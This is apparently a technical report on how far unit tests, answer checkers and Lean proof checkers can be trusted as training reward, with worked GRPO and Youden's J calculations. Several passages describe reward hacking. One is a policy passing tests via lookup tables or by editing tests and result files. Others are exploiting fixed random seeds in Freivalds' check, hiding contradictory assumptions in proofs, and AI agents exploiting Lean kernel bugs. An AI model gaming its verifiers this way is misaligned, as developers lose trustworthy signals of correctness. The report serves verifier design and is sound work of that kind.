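# Validating verifiers as test oracles: how far unit tests and checkers can be trusted as training reward

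## Verifiers, test oracles and the two ways they fail

A verifier is a program that accepts or rejects an AI model's output, such as a Python function, the answer to a mathematics problem or a formal proof, without human review. Developers of language models use verifiers both to score benchmarks and to train models. In training, the model makes many attempts at a task, the verifier marks each one, and the training algorithm makes attempts like the accepted ones more likely. The model therefore learns from the verifier's wrong verdicts as well as its right ones. Software engineers have worked since the 1970s on the underlying problem of how to tell whether a program did the right thing, and much of the vocabulary comes from them.

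The main verifiers here are unit tests, answer checkers and proof checkers. A unit test runs a program on one chosen input and compares the result with an expected value. A test suite is a collection of unit tests, and it accepts a program only if every test passes. An answer checker extracts the final answer from a longer response, converts it to a standard form and compares it with an answer key, using string rules, a numerical tolerance or symbolic algebra. A proof checker such as Lean checks that each step of a proof written in a formal language follows from the rules of logic. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, also treats language models as verifiers when they judge other models' answers. These judges make errors too, and are included below only for comparison.

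### The oracle problem

A *test oracle* is whatever decides whether a program's observed behaviour is correct. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015), which collected 694 publications on the subject, traces the term to William Howden in 1978. The oracle problem is that a tester can generate millions of inputs, but someone or something has to determine what the program should have done for each one.

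Checking an answer can take as much work as producing it. To confirm that 3 is the largest number in a list, a checker has to go through the whole list, just as it would to find the largest number. Elaine Weyuker argued in the early 1980s that a practical oracle is unusual and often does not exist, and that testers get by with partial ones. In *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing*, Cem Kaner illustrates her argument with the product of 1.465732 and 2.74312. Anyone can reject an answer of 7,000,000 at a glance, but one has to do the multiplication to know whether the answer is 4.0207 or 4.0217.

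For some tasks, checking an answer is far easier than finding one. Two proposed factors can be checked by multiplying them, and a proof checker can confirm in seconds a proof that took months to find. Unit tests are a partial oracle that covers only a few inputs, for which the right results are already known. Another partial oracle uses a relation between results. Shuffling a list should not change its largest number, so a program meant to find that number is wrong if it returns 3 for [1,2,3] and 1 for [3,2,1]. The tester can see this without knowing the right answer. However, a program that returns the smallest number would always pass this check.

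Barr and colleagues define the possible failures precisely. Let *a* be a record of what the tester did to a program and what the program did in response. An oracle *D* maps such records to true (acceptable) or false. The ground truth *G* is an imaginary oracle that is always right. *D* is *sound* if D(a) ⇒ G(a), meaning that everything it accepts is correct, and *complete* if G(a) ⇒ D(a), meaning that it accepts everything correct. An oracle cannot in general be both. Either one alone is trivial to get, since an oracle that rejects everything is sound and an oracle that accepts everything is complete.

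*D* may be undefined for some records, so a tester's oracle sometimes gives no verdict. A training loop, however, needs a number for every output, and a response that the checker cannot parse, or that ran out of time, usually scores zero, like a wrong one. *D* also applies to one piece of behaviour, whereas a test suite used as a verifier is used to judge a whole program. Even if every expected value in the suite is right, the suite can accept a wrong program because no test covers an input on which it fails.

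### "False positive" and "sound"

Software testing and model training have each settled on names for the two possible errors, but they use those names in opposite senses. Gupta and Joshi, like most authors who write about training, call it a false positive when the verifier rewards an incorrect response. In ASTQB's *Glossary of Software Testing Terms v3*, a false-positive result is one that reports a defect where none exists, so a correct program fails. *GAssert* (2021), which describes a tool for improving the assertions that programmers put into their code, also uses the testers' sense, in which a false positive is a correct program state where the assertion fails. The senses differ because testers are looking for bugs, so "positive" means that a bug was reported, whereas in training it means that the model was rewarded.

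| | Wrong output accepted | Correct output rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Training literature, as in Gupta and Joshi | false positive | false negative |
| ASTQB | false-negative (false-pass) result | false-positive (false-fail) result |
| Kaner | miss | false alarm |
| Usage from here on | false acceptance | false rejection |

"Sound" also has more than one meaning. Xie, Naik and colleagues, in *Soundness and its Role in Bug Detection Systems*, trace it to logic, where a sound system proves only valid arguments. In bug detection, it came to mean that a tool can find every error of a certain class. Static analysis, which examines a program without running it, adopted this second meaning. In *Soundness and completeness*, the software engineer Bertrand Meyer defines a sound analysis as one that reports all errors and a complete one as one that reports only errors. He argues that, for a tool that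 passes or rejects its input, this agrees with the definition in logic, because if the tool reports every error, then whatever it passes is free of error. He was replying to a reader who objected that his definition reversed the one in logic. Barr and colleagues define soundness the same way as Meyer.

The agreement holds only while everyone has the same claim in mind. Meyer's example is an analyser that mistakes live code for dead code. The mistake makes a style checker incomplete, because it raises a false alarm, but it makes a compiler that deletes dead code unsound. For tools that watch a program run, the convention is reversed, and a sound analysis typically warns only of true bugs, according to the abstract of a 2016 talk at the programming conference SPLASH. Unit tests run the program, so someone used to that convention could take "a sound test suite" to mean one that never fails correct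 code.

In this report, a sound verifier makes no false acceptances and a complete verifier makes no false rejections, both relative to a stated specification. The definitions refer to a specification because nobody has access to *G*. We can only compare a verdict with a written account of what counts as correct, and that account may have gaps.

### One small suite, wrong in both directions

A test suite can produce a false acceptance even when all its expected values are correct. For example, a task might be to return the largest number in a list, with three tests that expect 3 for [1,2,3], 5 for [5] and 4 for [0,4]. A program that returns the last element passes all three, because each list happens to end with its largest number, but it returns 1 instead of 3 for [3,1].

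Adding the test [3,1]→3 rules out that program, but not one that returns the larger of the first and last elements, which fails only on inputs like [1,3,2]. If that test is added too, a program that starts its running maximum at zero still passes, even though it wrongly returns 0 for [-2,-1]. No finite list of examples rules out every wrong program.

Suppose a fourth test, added to the original three, calls the program on an empty list and requires an error with the message "list is empty". The task did not mention empty lists or the wording of an error message. A program that uses Python's built-in `max` function solves the task, but its error on an empty list has Python's own wording, so the suite falsely rejects it. An incorrect program that returns the last element still passes all four tests if it happens to raise an error with the expected words. The fourth test makes the suite stricter,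 but the suite is still unsound and is now also incomplete.

### Where the error enters

It helps to keep apart four places where such an error can start, because each calls for a different repair.

The specification can be wrong or incomplete. "Return the largest number" leaves open what to do with an empty list, and the fourth test required behavior that no reader of the task could have known about. Formal proofs have this weakness as well. Gupta and Joshi point out that Lean's kernel, the core program that checks the steps, certifies that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement captures the problem somebody meant to pose.

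The reference solution or the expected value can be wrong. If the suite listed [0,4]→0, it would reject every correct program. Checking the suite against the reference solution will not expose such a mistake if the expected values came from that solution.

An error can also be in the checking code, which includes the choice of inputs, the extraction of the answer and the comparison. The missing [3,1] is one example. Gupta and Joshi open their survey with another, a checker that compares strings and so treats "1/2" and "0.5" as different answers.

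Finally, the environment in which the check runs can cause errors. Kaner relays an example from the tester Doug Hoffman in which a test expects a network printer to print a page within one minute, but another computer has just sent the printer a long document, so the test fails although the program did everything right. Similarly, a correct but slow program can fail a time limit on an overloaded machine. The environment can also cause more serious errors, in the form of false acceptances, if the program under test can edit the tests or the file that records the result.

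Gupta and Joshi also list four points where errors can enter, but they separate answer extraction and configuration from the checker, and they treat a misspecified task as a separate issue that arises mostly where a judge grades against a written list of criteria. For unit tests, it seems better to include the specification as its own point in the list, because a developer can correct every line of the checking code and still have a suite that tests for the wrong thing.

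### From verdict to reward

*Tulu 3* (2024), a recipe for training language models after their initial training on text, introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a second model to predict which answers people prefer and uses its predictions as the reward. RLVR replaces that model with a verification function, or verifier. For each prompt, the model being trained, called the *policy*, samples one or more outputs. The verifier scores each output, usually 1 for accepted and 0 for rejected. The algorithm then adjusts the policy to make higher-scoring outputs more likely.

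*Tulu 3* used an algorithm called PPO for the adjustment, which in its usual form needs another large model to estimate how well the policy should be expected to do. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) did away with that model. Its algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization or GRPO, samples a group of *G* outputs for the same prompt and compares each one with the rest. If output *i* has reward *r<sub>i</sub>*, its *advantage* is

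$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation. A positive advantage makes the output more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. The full objective also limits how far a single update can move the policy and penalises drift from a reference model.

A wrong verdict can make training reinforce a mistake it should discourage. Suppose the policy writes sixteen programs for the largest-number task: twelve correct, two that return the last element, and two that crash. A sound and complete verifier accepts only the twelve correct programs, which get an advantage of about +0.58 each, while the other four get −1.73 each. The three-test suite accepts fourteen, including the two last-element programs, which now get +0.38 each, the same as the correct ones.

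The suite with the extra error message can do worse. Suppose one of the last-element programs happens to raise an error with the expected wording and none of the twelve correct programs does. The verifier then accepts only one of the sixteen outputs, and that output is wrong. Its advantage is +3.87, because GRPO scales up a success that is rare within its group, while the correct programs get −0.26 each. If no program had matched the wording, all sixteen rewards would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing from the prompt. The group comparison cannot distinguish a rare good solution from a rare lucky one. Gupta and Joshi conclude more generally that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including false acceptances.

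### A test for bugs and a test for reward

Many people who work on RLVR regard its rewards as close to error-free. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) names "absence of reward model error" as the method's key advantage, with one exception: the model may find solutions that pass the check without being correct. That exception covers every false acceptance, and the account omits false rejections. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (V, 2026) says that RLVR inherits its verifier's errors, but in the next sentence calls the verifier in mathematics and code exact. A test suite is exact in the sense that it is usually deterministic and has no learned parameters that could drift. But it establishes only whether a program passes its own tests, and an incorrect program can pass them, as the last-element program does.

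The confidence probably comes partly from the long success of unit tests in ordinary software work, where mistakes in the tests do less harm. If a suite written to find bugs misses one, the bug stays in the program until a reviewer or user finds it, and the program does not change in response to the gap. If the suite raises a false alarm, someone reads the failure, sees that the test is wrong and fixes it. Kaner thinks that most people testing by hand would avoid both of the mistakes Hoffman described, but that an automated test would make both.

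Nobody reads the failures during training. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes R1-Zero, a model whose accuracy reward came from answer matching in mathematics and from a fixed set of test cases in competition programming. DeepSeek-AI avoided learned reward models for these tasks because it had seen policies exploit them. Each training step used 32 questions with 16 outputs apiece, and training ran for 10,400 steps, or 1.6 passes through the data. The verifiers therefore gave about 5.3 million verdicts, roughly 26 for each question. A gap in one question's tests can cause wrong answers to be rewarded a couple of dozen times, and a gap that many questions share can do so many thousands of times. Each reward makes the policy more likely to produce the same kind of answer again.

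How much of this happens depends on the kind of error. An error is *random* if its probability depends only on whether the output is correct, and not on anything else about the output's content, as when a test occasionally fails on a busy machine. It is *systematic* if it recurs whenever the prompt or the output has some property. A systematic false acceptance is *exploitable* if the policy can produce that property often enough for training to reinforce it. The three-test suite's error is systematic. Whether it is exploitable depends on the policy as well as the tests. A strong model will rarely return the last element when asked for the largest, since the correct program is just as short. But on a task the model cannot yet solve, such a shortcut may be the only output that gets any reward.

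## What can be proved about a test suite or a checker

Each test added to the largest-number suite removed one wrong program and left others. Any finite suite that omits an input the task allows will accept some wrong program. Suppose the suite contains inputs *x<sub>1</sub>*, …, *x<sub>n</sub>* with correct expected values *y<sub>1</sub>*, …, *y<sub>n</sub>*, and the task allows at least one other input, *z*. A program can look up its input in the list of tests, return the stored value if it finds one, and otherwise return something that is wrong for *z*. This program passes every test and fails on *z*. The construction works for any *n*, so no finite suite is sound for a task with infinitely many inputs.

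A policy that can read or guess the tests can write this program. Hiding the tests blocks the lookup table but does not make the suite sound. The last-element program, for example, passed its three tests without using any knowledge of them.

### Reliable and valid criteria

In 1972 Edsger Dijkstra wrote that testing "can be used to show the presence of bugs, but never their absence". In *Toward a theory of test data selection*, Goodenough and Gerhart (1975) proved that a properly structured test can show their absence if its *test criterion* meets two conditions. A test criterion is a rule for deciding which test sets are thorough enough, such as "run every statement at least once". As Zhu, Hall and May describe the conditions in *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy*, a criterion is *reliable* if a program that passes one test set satisfying it passes all such sets. It is *valid* if,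 whenever the program is wrong, some test set satisfying the criterion makes it fail.

The theorem follows by contradiction. Suppose a wrong program passes a test set that satisfies a reliable and valid criterion. By validity, the program fails some other set that satisfies the criterion, but by reliability, it passes that set too.

It is hard to know that a criterion is both reliable and valid. For the last-element program, the criterion "use only lists that end with their largest number" is reliable, because the program passes every such test, but it is not valid. The criterion "use any one list" is valid, because [3,1] satisfies it and exposes the fault, but it is not reliable, because [1,2,3] also satisfies it and does not expose the fault. Weyuker and Ostrand pointed out in 1980 that every criterion has at least one of the two properties for any given program. It is valid if some test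 set satisfying it makes the program fail, and reliable if the program passes them all. Which property a criterion has therefore depends on the program, so a developer cannot establish both once and rely on them for programs that a policy has yet to write.

Goodenough and Gerhart also showed by example that running all of a program's statements, or all its paths, is usually not enough. The last-element program has one statement and one path, so the test [1,2,3]→3 gives it complete coverage.

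### Howden's theorem

Howden (1976), in *Reliability of the Path Analysis Testing Strategy*, called a test set reliable for a program *P* if it reveals an error whenever *P* is incorrect. A finite reliable set always exists, because one failing input is enough if *P* is incorrect, and any set will do if *P* is correct. But Howden proved that no effective procedure can find a reliable set for every program.

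One proof uses the halting problem. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it eventually stops. Take the simple specification "return 0 for every whole number *n*". For any program *M*, let *P* be the program that, given *n*, runs *M* for *n* steps and returns 1 if *M* has stopped by then and 0 otherwise.

1. *P* always finishes, because it runs *M* for only *n* steps.
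2. *P* meets the specification exactly when *M* never stops.
3. Suppose some procedure could produce a finite reliable test set for *P*. We could run *P* on each of those inputs. If *P* failed one, *M* stops. If *P* passed them all, *P* would have to be correct, so *M* never stops.
4. The procedure would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

The same construction shows that no algorithm can decide whether two programs are equivalent (give the same output for every input), because *P* is equivalent to the program "return 0" exactly when *M* never stops. So even with a perfect reference solution to supply the correct outputs, a tester still has to find an input on which a faulty program gives a different one.

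In Howden's theorem, the procedure can inspect the program before choosing the tests. Training is harder because the test suite is usually fixed before the policy writes anything, and it must judge every program the policy produces. Zhu and colleagues write that after these results, research on testing moved from ideal criteria to practical approximations.

### Small domains and restricted faults

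A test suite can guarantee that a program is correct if there are few enough inputs to test them all. A function of two bytes has only 65,536 possible inputs, but a function of two 32-bit integers has about 1.8 × 10<sup>19</sup>, which would take 585 years to test at a billion a second. The guarantee also assumes that the program always gives the same result for the same input. A program that reads the clock or counts its own calls can pass every test and fail later.

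Another way is to limit which wrong programs are possible. *Finiteness and Bounds of Complete Test Point Sets for Program Verification* (1976) assumes that a program and its correct version both belong to a known finite set of programs. A finite set of test inputs is then enough to establish whether the two are equivalent, and the expected number of inputs is at most the logarithm of the number of programs. For example, the test [-3,-1,-2]→-1 eliminates all three wrong programs from the largest-number example. The program that returns the last element gives -2, the one that returns the larger of the first and last elements also gives -2, and the one that keeps a running maximum starting at zero gives 0.

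The class can even be infinite. Two different polynomials of degree at most five agree on at most five points, so tests at six different points tell any such polynomial from all the others. In *Testing Software Design Modeled by Finite-State Machines*, Chow accepts that the general problem is unsolvable and limits the method to control structures that can be modeled by a finite-state machine, a device that moves between a fixed number of states as inputs arrive. The tester still has to assume a limit on the number of states in the program, because a program with enough extra states could behave correctly through the longest test and fail only on longer inputs.

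None of these guarantees hold if the program is outside the class, and a policy that writes Python can write almost anything. A developer can sometimes enforce the assumption by restricting the form of the answer. If a task asks for the six coefficients of a polynomial instead of code, the parser can reject everything else, and six test points checked in exact arithmetic make a sound and complete verifier.

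### Answers that come with a certificate

Suppose a model answers that the greatest common divisor of 252 and 105 is 21. A checker can confirm by division that 21 divides both numbers, but so do 3 and 7. If the model also supplies the integers -2 and 5, the checker can confirm that

$$-2 \times 252 + 5 \times 105 = 21.$$

Any number that divides both 252 and 105 divides the left-hand side, so it divides 21 and cannot be larger. The two integers are a *certificate*, and a small extension of Euclid's algorithm computes them along with the answer.

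*Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) calls an algorithm certifying if, for an input *x*, it returns an answer *y* and a certificate *w* showing that *y* is correct. A checker takes all three and checks *w*. This check has to be trivial, and there has to be a simple proof that a valid *w* implies a correct *y*. The second requirement excludes a certificate that only records every step the program took. A checker could easily confirm the record, but concluding that *y* is correct would also require a proof that the program is correct.

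McConnell and colleagues trace much of their interest in the idea to a bug. In 1991, LEDA, a software library for graph and geometry problems, acquired a program that decided whether a graph is *planar*, meaning it can be drawn with no edges crossing. Its developers had tested it on a small number of graphs. In 1993 a researcher sent them a graph that the program had reported as non-planar, along with a drawing of it without crossings. The algorithm was correct but the implementation was not, and finding the mistake took days. The developers then changed the program to return evidence for either answer. For "planar" it returns the order of the edges around each point, and the checker counts points, edges and faces to see whether they satisfy Euler's formula. For "non-planar" it returns one of two patterns that no planar graph contains. The planarity module has 900 lines of code and its checkers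 have 130. Another LEDA module, which finds the largest possible set of edges with no shared endpoints, has 280 lines and its checker has 26.

A user can trust such a checker without knowing why certificates exist. Soundness needs only a one-paragraph proof that any graph containing a forbidden pattern is non-planar. Kuratowski's theorem that every non-planar graph contains such a pattern is needed only for completeness. During training, completeness also depends on what the model was asked for. A model that correctly answers "non-planar" but supplies no valid pattern gets no reward, which is a false rejection only if the model was not asked to justify its answer.

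Some yes-or-no questions have short certificates for only one answer. An assignment of true and false values that makes a logical formula true certifies that the formula can be made true. Most complexity theorists expect that formulas that cannot be made true have no short certificates in general. A verifier that accepts only assignments that make the formula true is sound, but it can never reward a model for recognising an impossible formula. McConnell and colleagues prove that a question has polynomial-length certificates for both answers, checkable in polynomial time, only if it belongs to the class NP ∩ coNP. They add that longer certificates can still be useful in practice.

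The checker also needs its own copy of the input. To check a sorting program, it has to confirm both that the output is in order and that it contains the same elements as the input, because an empty list is always in order. If the program can alter the copy of the input used for this comparison, it can make it match the output.

A checker is itself a program and can have bugs. *Does Your Result Checker Really Check?* (2004) applied formal methods to checkers from LEDA and found an error in one of its case studies. But checkers are short, so proving them correct is feasible. Rizkallah did this for a shortest-path checker in *A Simpl Shortest Path Checker Verification*.

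A certificate establishes that one answer to one input is correct. When the model's output is itself a program, a certificate checker replaces the expected values, so a tester can use any input and get a trustworthy verdict on each run. The number of runs is still finite, so the earlier argument about finite suites still applies to the program as a whole.

### Checking a program by questioning it

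Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan developed a theory of checkers for ordinary programs that return no certificate. Their checker may call the program again on other inputs and may toss coins. Given a program *P* that is supposed to compute a function *f*, and a particular input *x*, the checker has to meet two conditions, as McConnell and colleagues describe them:

- If *P* is correct on every input, the checker accepts with high probability.
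- If *P(x)* ≠ *f(x)*, the checker rejects with high probability.

If *P* is right about *x* but wrong on other inputs, the checker may accept or reject. It can therefore reject a correct answer because *P* returned a wrong result for a follow-up query.

One of Blum and Kannan's examples is graph isomorphism, the question of whether two graphs are the same apart from the names of their points. Suppose the program reports that graphs *G* and *H* are different. The checker secretly tosses a coin to pick *G* or *H*, shuffles the names of that graph's points, and runs the program to test whether the result is the same as *G*. If the graphs are different, a correct program's answer always matches the coin. If they are the same, the shuffled graph contains no information about the coin, so the program's answer matches it only half the time. A false claim therefore survives 20 rounds with probability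 1/2<sup>20</sup>, about one in a million. McConnell and colleagues object that Blum and Kannan allow a checker to be arbitrarily complicated, as long as it is fast enough, and then assume that it contains no mistakes.

### Freivalds' check

A method published by Rūsiņš Freivalds in the late 1970s needs neither a certificate nor follow-up questions. Someone has multiplied two *n* × *n* matrices *A* and *B* and claims that the product is *C*. The obvious check is to multiply them again, which takes on the order of *n*<sup>2.37</sup> operations with the fast method cited in the University of Washington's *Randomized Algorithms and Probabilistic Analysis* and *n*<sup>3</sup> with the schoolbook one. Freivalds' check takes on the order of *n*<sup>2</sup>. The lecture notes *Using randomness in algorithms* give these steps:

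1. Choose a vector *r* of *n* entries, each 0 or 1 at random.
2. Compute *Br*, then *A(Br)*, and separately *Cr*.
3. Accept if *A(Br)* = *Cr*, and otherwise reject.

If *C* = *AB*, the two results are equal for every *r*, so the check never rejects a correct product. Now suppose *C* is wrong, and let *D* = *AB* − *C*. At least one entry of *D*, say the one in row *i* and column *j*, is not zero. The check accepts only if *Dr* is zero, and in particular only if

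$$D_{ij}\,r_j + \sum_{k \neq j} D_{ik}\,r_k = 0.$$

Once all the entries of *r* except *r<sub>j</sub>* are chosen, the sum is fixed, and changing *r<sub>j</sub>* from 0 to 1 changes the left-hand side by *D<sub>ij</sub>*, which is not zero. At most one of the two values of *r<sub>j</sub>* can satisfy the equation, so a wrong product passes with probability at most 1/2.

For example, let

$$A = \begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\quad B = \begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix},\quad C = \begin{pmatrix}2&3\\4&8\end{pmatrix}.$$

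The last entry of *C* should be 7. With *r* = (1,0), *A(Br)* and *Cr* are both (2,4), so the check accepts. With *r* = (0,1), *A(Br)* is (3,7) and *Cr* is (3,8), so it rejects. It also rejects for (1,1) and accepts for (0,0), so it detects the error for two of the four vectors.

If the rounds are independent, a wrong product passes 20 of them with probability at most 1/2<sup>20</sup>, or 1 in 1,048,576. If a training run involved 5.3 million verdicts, as R1-Zero's did, and every output was wrong and as hard to catch as the bound allows, about five would still get through. Forty rounds would reduce the expected number to about five millionths. The arithmetic has to be exact, because with floating-point numbers the two sides can differ by rounding. The checker then needs a tolerance, and neither guarantee holds as stated.

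The bound also requires that *C* not depend on *r*, because the probability is taken over *r* with *C* already fixed. If the program knows in advance that *r* will be (1,0), it only has to get the first column right. With 20 known vectors and matrices larger than 20 × 20, there is always a wrong *C* that passes every round, and for large matrices, constructing one takes less work than multiplying. During training, the policy can exploit fixed vectors without knowing them. If the verifier uses the same random seed at every step, some wrong answers pass every time, and the training algorithm reinforces whichever of them the policy produces. Drawing new vectors after each output prevents this, provided that the code under test cannot read or predict them. *Matrix Multiplication Verification Using Coding Theory* (Bennett, Gajulapalli and colleagues, 2024) calls it a longstanding challenge to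 remove even part of the randomness while staying faster than multiplication.

Random hidden tests for ordinary programs resemble Freivalds' check, but they have no comparable bound on the chance of missing an error. Every wrong matrix fails Freivalds' check for at least half of the possible vectors, whereas a wrong program may fail on only one input in a trillion. Random sampling can bound a program's failure rate on similar inputs, but it cannot show that the program never fails.

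### What Lean's kernel guarantees

A formal proof is also a certificate. A person or a model can find it by any method, even an unverified search program, because Lean turns the result into a fully explicit proof and its kernel checks that proof against the statement. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends stricter checks when whoever wrote a proof may be trying to mislead, and it includes unreviewed AI proofs in this category. The editor can show its usual sign of success even if an earlier lemma used `sorry`, a placeholder for a missing proof, so a user should also list the axioms, or assumptions, that the theorem depends on. For the highest risks, which include "unaligned AI", the reference recommends a tool called comparator. The person setting the problem writes the statement in a trusted file. Comparator builds the submitted proof in isolation, rechecks it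 outside that environment with the kernel, an independent checker or both, and confirms that it proves the trusted statement.

Even this requires trusting the software itself, and in the summer of 2026 several bugs were found that each let the kernel accept a proof of a contradiction, from which any theorem follows. *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) describes one that Patrick Hulin found in July with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and which did not affect comparator. Six days later, *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) fixed another, which did affect comparator. The independent checker nanoda did not have that bug, but it had a different one, and an attacker could exploit both in a single proof. According to *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug 14576*, a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers, passed a week-old version of nanoda too. In August, *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) fixed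 further bugs, one of which Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had reported using the company's internal models. An OpenAI agent then wrote two exploits for that bug, and nanoda rejected both, but it accepted a false proof based on another of the bugs.

The developers fixed these faults quickly, and a proof written in good faith is very unlikely to trigger one. But models can find such faults when asked, so anyone who uses Lean as a reward should update it promptly and run more than one checker.

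The kernel can also reject valid proofs. Its test for whether two expressions are equal by definition is sound but incomplete, and since August it has by default rejected numbers larger than 128 MB. A proof's author can usually get around such limits by writing out more steps.

### The formal statement and its intended meaning

Suppose the kernel and everything around it are perfect. A developer wants a proved program for the largest-number task and specifies that, for every list of integers, the function *f* must return a value at least as large as every element. A program that adds up the absolute values of the elements satisfies this specification. Lean would accept a proof that it does, even though the program returns 6 for [1,2,3].

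The specification should also require the result to be an element of the list. But with that clause added, no function satisfies the specification, because an empty list has no elements to return. The verifier then rejects every program, including the intended one, until someone restricts the statement to non-empty lists. Relative to what the developer wanted, the first version led to false acceptances and the second to false rejections, although the kernel checked programs correctly against each version.

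A theorem can also be true only because its assumptions contradict each other, since any conclusion follows from a contradiction. Rute (2025) warned on a Lean forum that an AI could make a proof look believable by placing inconsistent assumptions before the theorem. Comparator blocks this when the policy supplies only the proof, but not when the policy also writes the statement or when the person who wrote the trusted file included contradictory assumptions by mistake.

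The gap exists in large verified systems too. seL4 is an operating-system kernel with a machine-checked proof of security. Its developers say that the confidentiality proof covers only the channels in the formal model, which excludes timing channels, where an attacker infers a secret from how long something takes. Adams, in *Proof Auditing Formalised Mathematics*, argues that formalised proofs of major theorems need independent audits because formalisation itself can go wrong. A proof checker can't do the whole audit, because what somebody meant to ask is not a formal object. A second formal statement can help, for instance a proof that [3,1] must give 3, but a person still has to judge whether that statement is right.

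### Where a sound and complete checker exists

The table assumes that the checking code is correct and out of the program's reach.

| Task | Check | Wrong output accepted? | Correct output rejected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split a number into two factors larger than 1 | Multiply them | Never | Never |
| Find a greatest common divisor, with the two integers | Two divisions and one equation | Never | Never |
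| Multiply two matrices exactly | Freivalds' check, *k* rounds, hidden vectors | Probability at most 1/2<sup>k</sup> | Never |
| Write a deterministic function of two bytes | Run all 65,536 inputs | Never, if the expected values are right | Never, if the expected values are right |
| Prove a fixed statement in Lean | Kernel | Never, for that statement | Occasionally, because of the kernel's limits |
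| Write a program for an unlimited range of inputs | Finite test suite | Possible for any suite | Possible if a test requires more than the task does |

Most programming tasks used for training belong in the last row. A developer can sometimes move a task to a higher row by asking for a certificate, or for a program with a proof that it meets a formal specification. This makes the task harder for the policy, and someone has to write the specification. For the remaining tasks, a passing result is evidence of correctness, and its strength depends on how the tests were chosen and what kinds of wrong programs the policy tends to write.

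## What can be proved about training on a faulty verifier

Because no finite test suite is sound for an open-ended task, a developer needs to know how much error training can tolerate. If the errors are random, meaning that they depend only on whether an output is correct, whether training helps or harms depends on the sign of a single number. William Youden proposed it in 1950 for rating medical tests. Let *t* be the share of correct outputs that the verifier accepts and *f* the share of wrong outputs that it accepts. Youden's J is

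$$J = t - f.$$

A sound and complete verifier has J = 1. If J = 0, the verdict carries no information about correctness, and if J is negative, the verifier accepts wrong outputs at a higher rate than correct ones.

### Why the learning signal is proportional to J

Suppose a share *c* of the policy's outputs for some prompt is correct. The verifier accepts a share

$$m = ct + (1-c)f = f + cJ$$

of all the outputs. Rewards are 0 or 1, so their standard deviation is σ = √(*m*(1 − *m*)). A correct output earns *t* on average and a wrong one earns *f*, so their expected GRPO advantages are

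$$\frac{t-m}{\sigma} = \frac{(1-c)J}{\sigma} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{f-m}{\sigma} = -\frac{cJ}{\sigma}.$$

The gap between them is J/σ.

The sixteen programs for the largest-number task fit this formula. The three-test suite accepted all twelve correct programs and two of the four wrong ones, so J = 0.5, and the formula gives the correct programs an advantage of +0.38, as before. The suite with the extra error message accepted no correct program and one wrong one, so J = −0.25, and the correct programs' advantage is −0.26.

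To see how *c* changes during training, take a policy that chooses between one correct and one wrong output. Each output has an adjustable score, and its probability is proportional to the exponential of that score. A training step moves each score by the learning rate η, times the output's probability, times its advantage. The correct output's score rises by η*c*(1 − *c*)J/σ and the wrong output's score falls by the same amount. It follows that

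$$\frac{dc}{dt} = 2\eta\,[c(1-c)]^2\,\frac{J}{\sigma},$$

where the *t* in *dt* is training time. Every factor on the right except J is positive. The policy therefore becomes more accurate if J > 0, stays the same on average if J = 0, and becomes less accurate if J < 0. When there are several kinds of correct and wrong output, a smaller number replaces the 2. The more evenly the policy spreads its outputs over the different kinds, the smaller this number is and the slower the learning, but the sign still depends only on J.

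The result depends on several assumptions:

- The errors are random, and *t* and *f* stay fixed throughout training.
- Each prompt is separate, so training on one does not affect outputs for another. The outputs for a prompt fall into a finite number of kinds, and the policy can adjust the probability of each kind.
- The policy produces both correct and wrong outputs at the start.
- The steps are small, and the outputs are fresh samples from the current policy. The formula describes the average update. With a group of *G* outputs, actual updates fluctuate around it by an amount proportional to 1/√*G*.
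- No penalty holds the policy near a reference model. With such a penalty, training settles at a mixture of correct and wrong outputs, which is better than the reference model if J > 0 and worse if J < 0.

The derivation treats prompts separately, so J has to be positive for each prompt. A training set whose average J is 0.9 may include tasks with a wrong expected value, for which J is zero or negative. More training makes the policy worse on tasks where J is negative.

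### A test on programming problems

In January 2026, researchers tested these predictions by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on 10,239 Python problems. They used GRPO with eight programs per problem, no penalty for diverging from the reference model, and 1,410 training steps. They treated the unit tests' verdicts as correct and flipped them at random with chosen probabilities. The untrained model solved 12.8% of 594 held-out problems on the first attempt. The table gives the average over five runs for each setting.

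| J | Wrong outputs accepted | Correct outputs rejected | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The direction of change matches the sign of J in every row. The collapse at J = −0.1 is larger than one would expect from such a small negative value, possibly because programs cut off at the length limit scored zero whatever they contained, which added false rejections and lowered the real J.

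The two rows with J = 0.3 differ because of σ. With about 13% of outputs correct, J/σ is 1.6 if all the errors are false rejections and 0.7 if they are all false acceptances. False acceptances therefore slow learning more at this stage. According to the formula, false rejections slow it more once over half the outputs are correct, but no setting in the experiment came near that level.

The theory also predicts that if J is positive, random errors only delay learning, so all such runs should eventually reach the same accuracy. The runs ended too early to show this. The experiment is good evidence that the algebra holds for a real language model, but it planted exactly the errors that the theory assumes, so it cannot show whether the errors of real test suites are random.

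### When most of the reward goes to wrong outputs

Most accepted outputs can be wrong even when J is high. Suppose the verifier accepts 95% of correct outputs and 10% of wrong ones, so J = 0.85, and the task is so hard that only 2% of outputs are correct. Out of 1,000 outputs, the verifier accepts 19 of the 20 correct ones and 98 of the 980 wrong ones. Only 19 of the 117 rewards, about 16%, go to correct outputs.

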